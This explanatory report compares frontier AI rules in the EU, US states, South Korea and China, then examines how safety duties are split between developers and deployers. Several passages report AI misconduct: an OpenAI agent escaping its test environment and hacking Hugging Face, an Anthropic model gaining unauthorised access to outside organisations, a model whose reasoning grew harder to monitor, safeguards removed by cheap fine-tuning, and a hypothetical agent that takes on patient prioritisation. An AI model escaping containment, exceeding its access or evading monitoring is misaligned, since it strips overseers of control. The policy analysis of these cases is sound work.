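*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

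These powers let the Commission act against a model it considers dangerous, but they don't require developers to get its approval before release. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about existing copies of published weights.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office's ability to use the answers depends partly on its staff. Soares reports that 38 people work in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety team alone. They had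 also assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or sets priorities, a small team could spend much of its time on models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

### California, New York, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that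 a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's published promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise less. The law doesn't set a level of safety or let anyone block a release.

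New York nearly adopted an outcome rule. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the amended law instead imposes duties similar to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have let a court decide whether a release was reasonable, regardless of what the company's framework allowed. Developers objected that nobody could predict how a court would rule.

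South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, covers systems that were trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations and meet further conditions. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would be trivial for a large developer, although the developer might still obey the order to protect its business in the country.

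China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, and in practice regulators test a model before it goes public. A 2025 national standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

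Most of the risks in that standard concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The pass marks suit these risks better than catastrophic ones, since a model that explained how to make a pathogen in 5% of attempts would be extremely dangerous. China's authorities can therefore stop a release more easily than the others can, but they mainly check for different dangers.

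| Law | Who is covered | Main duty before release | Kind of rule | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Evaluate the model, then assess and mitigate systemic risks | Process, with reports to the regulator | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but doesn't approve it first |
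| California, SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the framework | Nobody under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the framework | Nobody under this law |
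| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers at or above $10^{26}$ operations that meet further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the ministry | Process | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Complete a security assessment and register | Process, with pass marks mainly for content | Regulators, by withholding registration |

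### Proposals in the US Congress

The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for them to give agencies access to certain advanced models before release, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's. For three years, it would also override state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New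 York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further than Congress.

In July, Obernolte introduced the frontier parts as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements, which include risk management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, would increase with the size of the developer. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes the audits as annual and says the government would license the auditors. Companies might look for lenient auditors. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

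The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk says these orders could suspend or limit a model, and violating one could cost $10 million. Imminent risk is hard to show for a model that nobody outside the company has used, so the power seems more useful after an alarming incident than as a check on release.

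A third proposal, from the Senate, goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of any model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

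This would be the only US measure described here with both a general safety duty and a power to block a release. Its strength would depend on details that the negotiators had not settled as of September, such as who runs the tests. If the government had to prove that a model was dangerous using only the company's own results, it could rarely block its release.

None of these proposals is law in December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Senate negotiators had published no text by then. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

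### How frontier safety frameworks work

The EU Code and the two state laws all rely on frontier safety frameworks, which companies began to write voluntarily in 2023. In a framework, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a capability threshold. The company has to choose which capabilities to test for, test often enough to notice when a model is close to a threshold, and decide who makes the final decision. The research group METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on the EU Code, that gives new developers a standard structure to fill in, though they still have to choose the thresholds.

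OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with a "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For models with a "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to such harm, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, so even the top rating doesn't ban release, and public safety depends on whether the safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, with its safeguards off, Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

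Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research and for models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. That may well be true, but the change shows how little a voluntary promise can guarantee, because a company is most likely to revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

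Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher one. It released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, is generally available, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. This is the staged access that the Code recommends, and it shows why a capability threshold alone can't determine who should be able to use a model.

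The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. A safety margin works when each model is slightly better than the last. If one model is just below the threshold and the next is far above it, the company will find out only by testing the new model, and only if the tests are good enough.

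### Companies write the criteria they are judged by

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it barely controls. She describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so the testers could not tell whether it was able to do it, and OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

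Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 50 and refuses 30. It scores 20% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they count as successes. With a threshold of 40%, how the company counts refusals is enough to decide whether it must add safeguards. OpenAI took the cautious option and counted them as successes, but another company could count them as failures and describe that as an equally technical decision.

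Her second example is harder to defend. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released the model. It relied on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend, as the main safeguard, and said it wouldn't accept any further loss of monitorability. Even if better measurements showed how much harder monitoring had become, they wouldn't establish how much loss is acceptable.

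The standard reply is again that developers know more than regulators and can adapt faster. A fixed EU test from 2024 would have been of little use for assessing agents that work for days. Martino Lena accepts much of this and thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that each developer has to explain its choice at every point and outsiders can compare the choices.

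The reply is convincing about what a model can do, but much less so about how much danger the public should accept, because knowing how a model works doesn't qualify a company to decide that. Companies also know more than governments partly because they limit outside access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although its chief executive promised a few days later to bring in outside evaluators. If governments had a right to access models before release, like the right the AI Office arguably has once a model is on the market, they could learn enough to set at least the most important thresholds themselves.

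For now, a public body could set the level of harm that developers' tests have to rule out and require an outside evaluator to repeat the most important tests.

### A common limit on capability

Companies could also agree on limits together. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers adopt evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), from the news site The Next Web, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

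$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words, or pieces of words, in a text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the one that came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to 1 in 4. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable, and a developer can measure perplexity with little computation during training, long before release.

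Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

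Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity is the only measure, because a developer could stay just within the limit and keep adding dangerous skills. Developers might still use perplexity as an early warning to decide when to run more expensive tests. The proposal also has no enforcement yet, so a company that refused to join could ignore it.

### Does a check at release come too late?

Before releasing their models, developers test them, give them access to company computers and have them write code and do research. A check at release would have come too late to prevent two incidents that happened during this period. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

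The AI Office judged both companies' voluntary documents insufficient and asked them for more information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such testing.

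The Act's text supports both sides of the question of whether its duties apply before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, a provider has no duties for an unreleased model. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duties as beginning when a model goes on the market, at which point the provider must also account for its development. That reading would still exclude a model that the company never releases.

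The Code's signatories promise to run lighter tests at set points during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But they send the full report to the AI Office only around the time of release. California requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The Obernolte-Trahan draft has a similar requirement for frameworks. China's measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

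OpenAI has begun to check models earlier. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

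Reviews at these points fit the risk better than a single check at the end, because each move gives the model more access or more users. The model can still do harm between reviews. If 1,000 copies each took one action a second, they could take 35,000 actions before the system stopped them. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough and when a pause should end.

Release still warrants its own check, because it exposes the model to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and because publishing the weights is irreversible. Internal use involves far fewer people, but a model that is too dangerous to release could still do serious damage inside the company, where it may have fewer safeguards and much better access to the company's systems, including those used to train its successors.

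An earlier check has drawbacks. The developer knows less about an unfinished model, and a government review before every experiment would slow down all research, including safety research. A law could avoid most of these problems by applying only when a company first gives a frontier model wide access to the company's systems or to the internet. The EU could build on Article 52 of the AI Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. This can happen while the model is still in training. The regulator could then ask how the company plans to contain the model, if the courts accept that the Act allows this.

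## How is responsibility for safety divided between developers and deployers?

A firm that builds a triage assistant can measure how often it misreads patients' notes. The hospital that buys it knows how many frail patients arrive on a winter night and how many nurses are on duty. Judging the risk requires both kinds of knowledge, and usually no single organisation has both. Laws and contracts therefore have to specify who must gather which information, who must share it and who must act on it.

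McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so it needs a limit on the force it applies. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The developer could build in either protection, but has to know where the robot will be used.

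They also ask how "upstream" tests of a general-purpose model could help the people who assess a "downstream" product. Suppose tests show that a language model tends to drop details from long documents. The danger depends on which details it drops. Safety engineers search for hazards using prompt words such as "omission" (something is missing) and "commission" (something is there that shouldn't be). In a triage assistant, an omission might be a summary that leaves out beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and can hide the fast pulse that warns of sepsis. The model's developer knows that it drops details and the hospital's doctors know about beta blockers, but someone has to combine the two facts to see the hazard. McDermid and colleagues consider doing this systematically for general-purpose models an open research problem.

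### Principles for dividing responsibility

Assigning responsibility to whoever controls the hazard works poorly when that party lacks information about it. On this principle, the hospital should be responsible for what happens in its emergency department because it can switch the assistant off at any time. But it has no reason to do so if it doesn't know about the dropped details.

If the duty goes to whoever has the information, a company can avoid responsibility by not gathering information. For example, a developer that never tests its model on long notes doesn't know how the model handles them. The duty therefore has to cover what a company could reasonably have found out as well as what it knows.

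Many economists and lawyers prefer to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose 100 hospitals use the assistant. The firm that built it could fix the fault for €300,000, or each hospital could pay €10,000 for extra medication checks. The checks would cost €1 million in total, so the firm should fix the fault. If only 10 hospitals write notes long enough to cause it, checks at those 10 would cost €100,000, which is less than the fix. But the firm may not know how long its customers' notes are, and the hospitals may not know that length matters.

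It also seems fair that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it does, and this rule discourages companies from selling products that do more damage than they are worth. But whoever profits can be unable to prevent the harm. A cloud company that hosts the model might earn more from each assessment than the triage firm does, but be unable to change the model or the hospital's staffing.

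Daniel Schnurr, a professor who studies the AI Act for the think tank CERRE, wants responsibility to fall on the actors best placed to manage risk. This approach sensibly combines control, information and cost, but it doesn't identify a single actor in the triage example. Lawmakers can instead give each organisation the duties it can perform and require it to tell the others what they need to know.

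### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act mostly makes the provider responsible for the system's design and the deployer responsible for its use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's duties, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the deployer's.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
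|---|---|---|
| Before use | Have the system assessed, sign the declaration, add the CE marking and register the system where required | Tell workers and their representatives if it will be used on them at work; public authorities must also check that it is registered |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
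| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep any logs under its control | Keep any logs under its control for at least six months |
| Danger | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Inform the provider and the authorities, and stop using it |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |
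| People affected | Tell the deployer how accurate the system is | For uses listed in Annex III, tell people that the system helps make decisions about them |

The deployer must stop using the system once it has reason to think the system could be dangerous even when used according to the instructions. For example, if a hospital's nurses find that a triage tool is unsafe, the hospital must stop using it without waiting for the provider to agree.

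Many deployers treat these duties as "the vendor's job", according to an IAPP article by a consultant who helps deployers prepare. The mistake is understandable because the provider has far more to do before the sale, but the provider can't train the hospital's nurses or notice that they have stopped reading the explanations.

These duties are among the postponed high-risk rules, so they don't apply yet. But providers and deployers must already help their staff understand AI. The European Parliament and Council weakened this requirement in July 2026, so an organisation must now take measures to support staff but doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

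### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. A similar rule covers manufacturers, so a company that sells a lift under its own name is responsible for the lift's AI safety component, even if another firm wrote the software.

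A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes are probably substantial. If the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a settings page the vendor supplied, it is harder to say whether the modification is substantial.

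The division depends largely on how broad the provider's first assessment was. A provider that assesses many settings and job types does more work before the sale, but its customers can then make more changes without a new assessment. Assessing only one narrow use saves the provider money but leaves customers to pay for reassessment later.

A system can also become unsafe because another system changes. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's first AI system scores how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system, from another vendor, monitors patients afterwards and raises alarms more readily for those with high scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its scores to make them more accurate for elderly patients, as its approved plan allows. If some patients move from "high risk" to "low risk", they will now have to deteriorate further before the second system alerts a nurse.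 Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and they may not know how each other's products work. The hospital connected the two systems, so it seems best placed to test them together after an update, but it can do so only if the first vendor announces the update.

The rule on new purposes is hard to apply when nobody decides to change the purpose. If a company gives all its employees a general assistant, HR staff may start by using it to summarise CVs and end up asking it to compare candidates. A strict reading of the rule would turn thousands of employers into providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees typed, while a lenient reading would let a company do much of its recruitment with a chatbot that nobody has assessed for the task.

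### What suppliers must share

The 2024 Act required the original provider to cooperate with an organisation that took over its role, and the European Parliament and Council made this duty more specific in 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

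A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies whose products become part of it to agree in writing what information, access and other help the provider will get. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* gives the Act's reason: these suppliers have an important role towards the provider. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted the cooperation duties to cover general-purpose models and breaches to be punishable. The final text lists AI models among the supplies that need an agreement, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking either rule.

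Only the rule on cooperation lets a company opt out by excluding high-risk use. The company can rely on this opt-out if someone repurposes its chatbot for triage, but it may still need a written agreement if the chatbot becomes a component of someone else's triage product. Schnurr pointed out this gap before the amendment was final, and the final text didn't close it.

A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), warns that suppliers may refuse to sell for high-risk uses if their duties are uncertain or excessive. Patients would then miss out on useful tools. The argument suits Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, but it has some merit. A small company that makes a database tool may not want to negotiate with every medical firm that uses it. The argument is weaker for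 faults the supplier already knows about, because disclosing them takes little effort and the customer might otherwise learn of them only when someone is injured.

Long supply chains make agreements harder to arrange. A triage firm may rent a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. CERRE (2025) says the Act barely addresses cloud platforms, although they could be crucial for sharing information. An agent might also consult a search engine whose owner doesn't know it is contributing to a high-risk system. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover the search engine, because being free to use doesn't make it open-source.

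### Building on a general-purpose model

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to firms that build on them. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do and let those firms meet their own obligations. The minimum contents are mostly technical facts, such as the kinds of input the model accepts, how to connect it to other software and what data went into its training. A triage firm that wants to know how the model handles long medical notes will probably have to ask for that information in its supply agreement or run its own tests.

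A firm that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on its own data, can become the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. A triage firm that used $10^{21}$ operations to teach the model medical abbreviations would be at one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it wouldn't become the model's provider, though it would still be the provider of the triage system.

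The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that they could remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A firm that did this would be far below the threshold, so it would have no duty to write new model documentation, and the original developer's documentation would describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one in use. For a high-risk product, the assessment of the finished system should reveal the difference, but most products built on general-purpose models don't need that assessment.

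### The ban on intimate images made without consent

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, sets different tests for providers and deployers. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such images. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. Safeguards could include cleaning the training data, refusing certain requests and filtering outputs. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such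 images.

If a clothing shop uses a photo editor with no safeguards to show customers how a coat would look on them, the editor's provider breaches the AI Act's new ban, but the shop doesn't, even if the editor once produces a nude image by accident. If an advertising agency bypasses a photo editor's safeguards to make a nude image of a singer, the agency is in breach, but the provider isn't as long as its safeguards were adequate and it responds to the misuse. If the agency makes the image with an editor that has no safeguards, both are in breach. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

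This division works well because each party is responsible for something it controls. The shop can't install filters in someone else's software, and the provider can't know what the agency intends. The same tests would work badly for a triage tool. No hospital intends to send sick patients home, so every hospital would pass a test based on purpose, including one that ignored repeated warnings.

Deployer duties don't apply to people using AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, according to Osborne Clarke (2026). A teenager who makes a non-consensual sexual image of a classmate at home therefore probably faces no penalty under the AI Act, though criminal law may still apply. It is also not yet clear exactly which safeguards count as adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar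 sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

### From the model maker to the nurse

In the triage example, the assistant overlooked a patient's beta blockers and so sent her home with sepsis. Any one of four parties could have prevented this.

The model maker knows that its model drops details from long documents and should say so clearly in the documentation. Once Article 25 applies, the supply agreement should give the triage firm enough access to measure the problem. The model maker can't be expected to know about beta blockers, since its customers also include law firms and travel agents.

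The triage firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to list the medical hazards that the general weakness could cause. It could test the assistant on several thousand long notes, compare the summaries with the originals, and might find that they often omit medication. A good remedy would be to have ordinary software copy the medication list directly from the patient's record, so that the model can't omit it. The instructions should warn about any details the assistant may still miss.

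The hospital is the deployer. It has to check that its records are complete, train the nurses, give them the authority to overrule the assistant, and monitor how the assistant performs. If two patients on beta blockers come back seriously ill in a month, the hospital should tell the firm and consider whether to stop using the assistant.

The nurse sees the patient and may notice that she is confused and grey, whatever the assistant reports about her pulse. The AI Act gives the nurse no duties of her own because the hospital is the deployer, but her profession's rules still bind her.

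Blame is hard to divide into shares, as some invented figures show. Each year, 100 patients with sepsis who take beta blockers arrive, and the assistant wrongly ranks 20 of them as safe to go home. With five minutes per patient, the nurses would catch 80% of these errors and send 4 sick patients home, whereas with one minute they would catch 40% and send 12 home.

| | Nurses have one minute | Nurses have five minutes |
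|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong for 20 patients | 12 sent home | 4 sent home |
| Assistant wrong for 5 patients, after a fix | 3 sent home | 1 sent home |

Of the 12 errors, the firm could have prevented 9 by fixing the assistant, and the hospital could have prevented 8 by giving nurses more time. These add up to more than 12 because either remedy would have saved many of the same patients. If each organisation had to answer only for harm that the other couldn't have prevented, neither would be responsible for most of these patients. Separate duties avoid this problem. The firm has to fix the assistant even if the hospital is short of staff, and the hospital has to staff its emergency department even if the assistant is faulty.

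### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from a person to a company. Before a car may legally drive itself, a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but must still insure it and keep it roadworthy. If a car can travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

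The company can't easily shift blame to its suppliers, because the authorities know from the start which company they authorised. It also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need. This arrangement gives one company the control, information and responsibility that the EU divides among providers, suppliers and deployers. But driving is a single task with established rules, whereas a hospital can use a triage tool in many ways that its developer can't control.

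Under the UK scheme, a car can ask the user-in-charge to take control, and that person becomes responsible again once the allotted time has passed, even if they haven't responded. This handover remains difficult because someone who has been watching a film may need longer to understand what is happening on the road than the designers assumed. The full scheme isn't in operation yet.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination and not physical safety, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from biased AI decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and how they had tested it. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and offer people a way to appeal against bad decisions. Only the state's attorney general could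 enforce the law.

A general duty of care covers cases that nobody thought to list, and neither party can escape it by pointing to the other's mistake. But companies complained that they couldn't tell in advance how much care was enough. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and the state then repealed and replaced it the same year, as Dhiman notes. Because of this and the EU's postponement, two of the best-known attempts to divide duties between developers and deployers have produced almost no practical experience.

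### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital can run the model on its own computers, test it as much as it likes and keep using the same version for years without a supplier changing it. But the developer doesn't know who is using the model, so it can't warn users about a new fault.

Supporters of lighter duties for open-source developers argue that people who share their work for free can't negotiate with everyone who downloads it, and that anyone can examine it. Critics reply that many open models come from large companies that have the money to test them, and that a small hospital supplier can't repeat those tests. The EU exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, from the written agreements. A developer would probably struggle to sign an agreement with thousands of anonymous users. The AI Office may write voluntary template contract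 terms, and a standard set of disclosures published with the weights could serve the same purpose if regulators accepted it.

The ban on intimate images raises a similar problem. It applies to a provider only if people can get the images without "significant technical modification". If somebody can remove an open model's safeguards in an hour by following an online guide, the developer will call this a significant modification, while victims will call it foreseeable misuse. The victims' view seems more convincing when the guide is popular and the developer knows about it, but a developer can do little about copies people have already downloaded.

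### Agents with broad access

Suppose a doctor's surgery gives an AI agent access to its email and calendar and asks it to "keep the appointments running smoothly". The agent notices that some patients sound more worried than others and starts offering them earlier appointments. It is now deciding who gets care first, though neither the surgery nor the developer intended this. Schnurr thinks the rule on new purposes doesn't suit this situation, because the purpose comes from the agent's own behaviour.

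The developer can point out that the surgery chose the task and gave the agent access. The developer doesn't know what is in the surgery's calendar, and CERRE agrees that agents shift much of the risk to decisions about deployment. The surgery can answer that it had no way to predict what the agent would do. The developer has watched the agent perform millions of tasks, designed the screen on which the surgery granted access, and chose which permissions were on by default.

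Each argument is strongest for different decisions. A developer could reasonably take responsibility for what an agent does when a customer keeps the default settings and gives it an ordinary instruction, because the developer can test that case. A customer who turns off a warning, or gives an appointment agent the password to the prescription system, has added a danger that the developer could only guess at. Telling these cases apart afterwards would require agents to record which permissions they used and who granted them.

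### Overseers who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

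With the invented figures above, a hospital with 100,000 patients a year would see 20 dangerous errors of this kind. A nurse who assesses 10,000 of those patients a year would encounter about two of the errors. She has one minute per patient to spot them among thousands of sound recommendations. If she misses one, she will be on record as having approved it.

There are good reasons to keep her responsible for something. She can see and hear things that never reach the assistant, and patients may want a person to answer for decisions about them. If she faced no consequences, she might approve every recommendation without looking. Removing her and her colleagues from the process would also let through the 8 of 20 errors that they catch.

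It makes sense to blame a nurse who oversees an AI system only for errors she had the time, information and authority to prevent. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to give overseers competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time and leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. Regulators could ask for evidence that the oversight works, such as how long nurses spend on each patient and how many planted errors they catch in exercises. If they catch only 40%, the hospital knows the safeguard is weak, and its managers are responsible if they keep relying on it.

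### Contracts that push risk downstream

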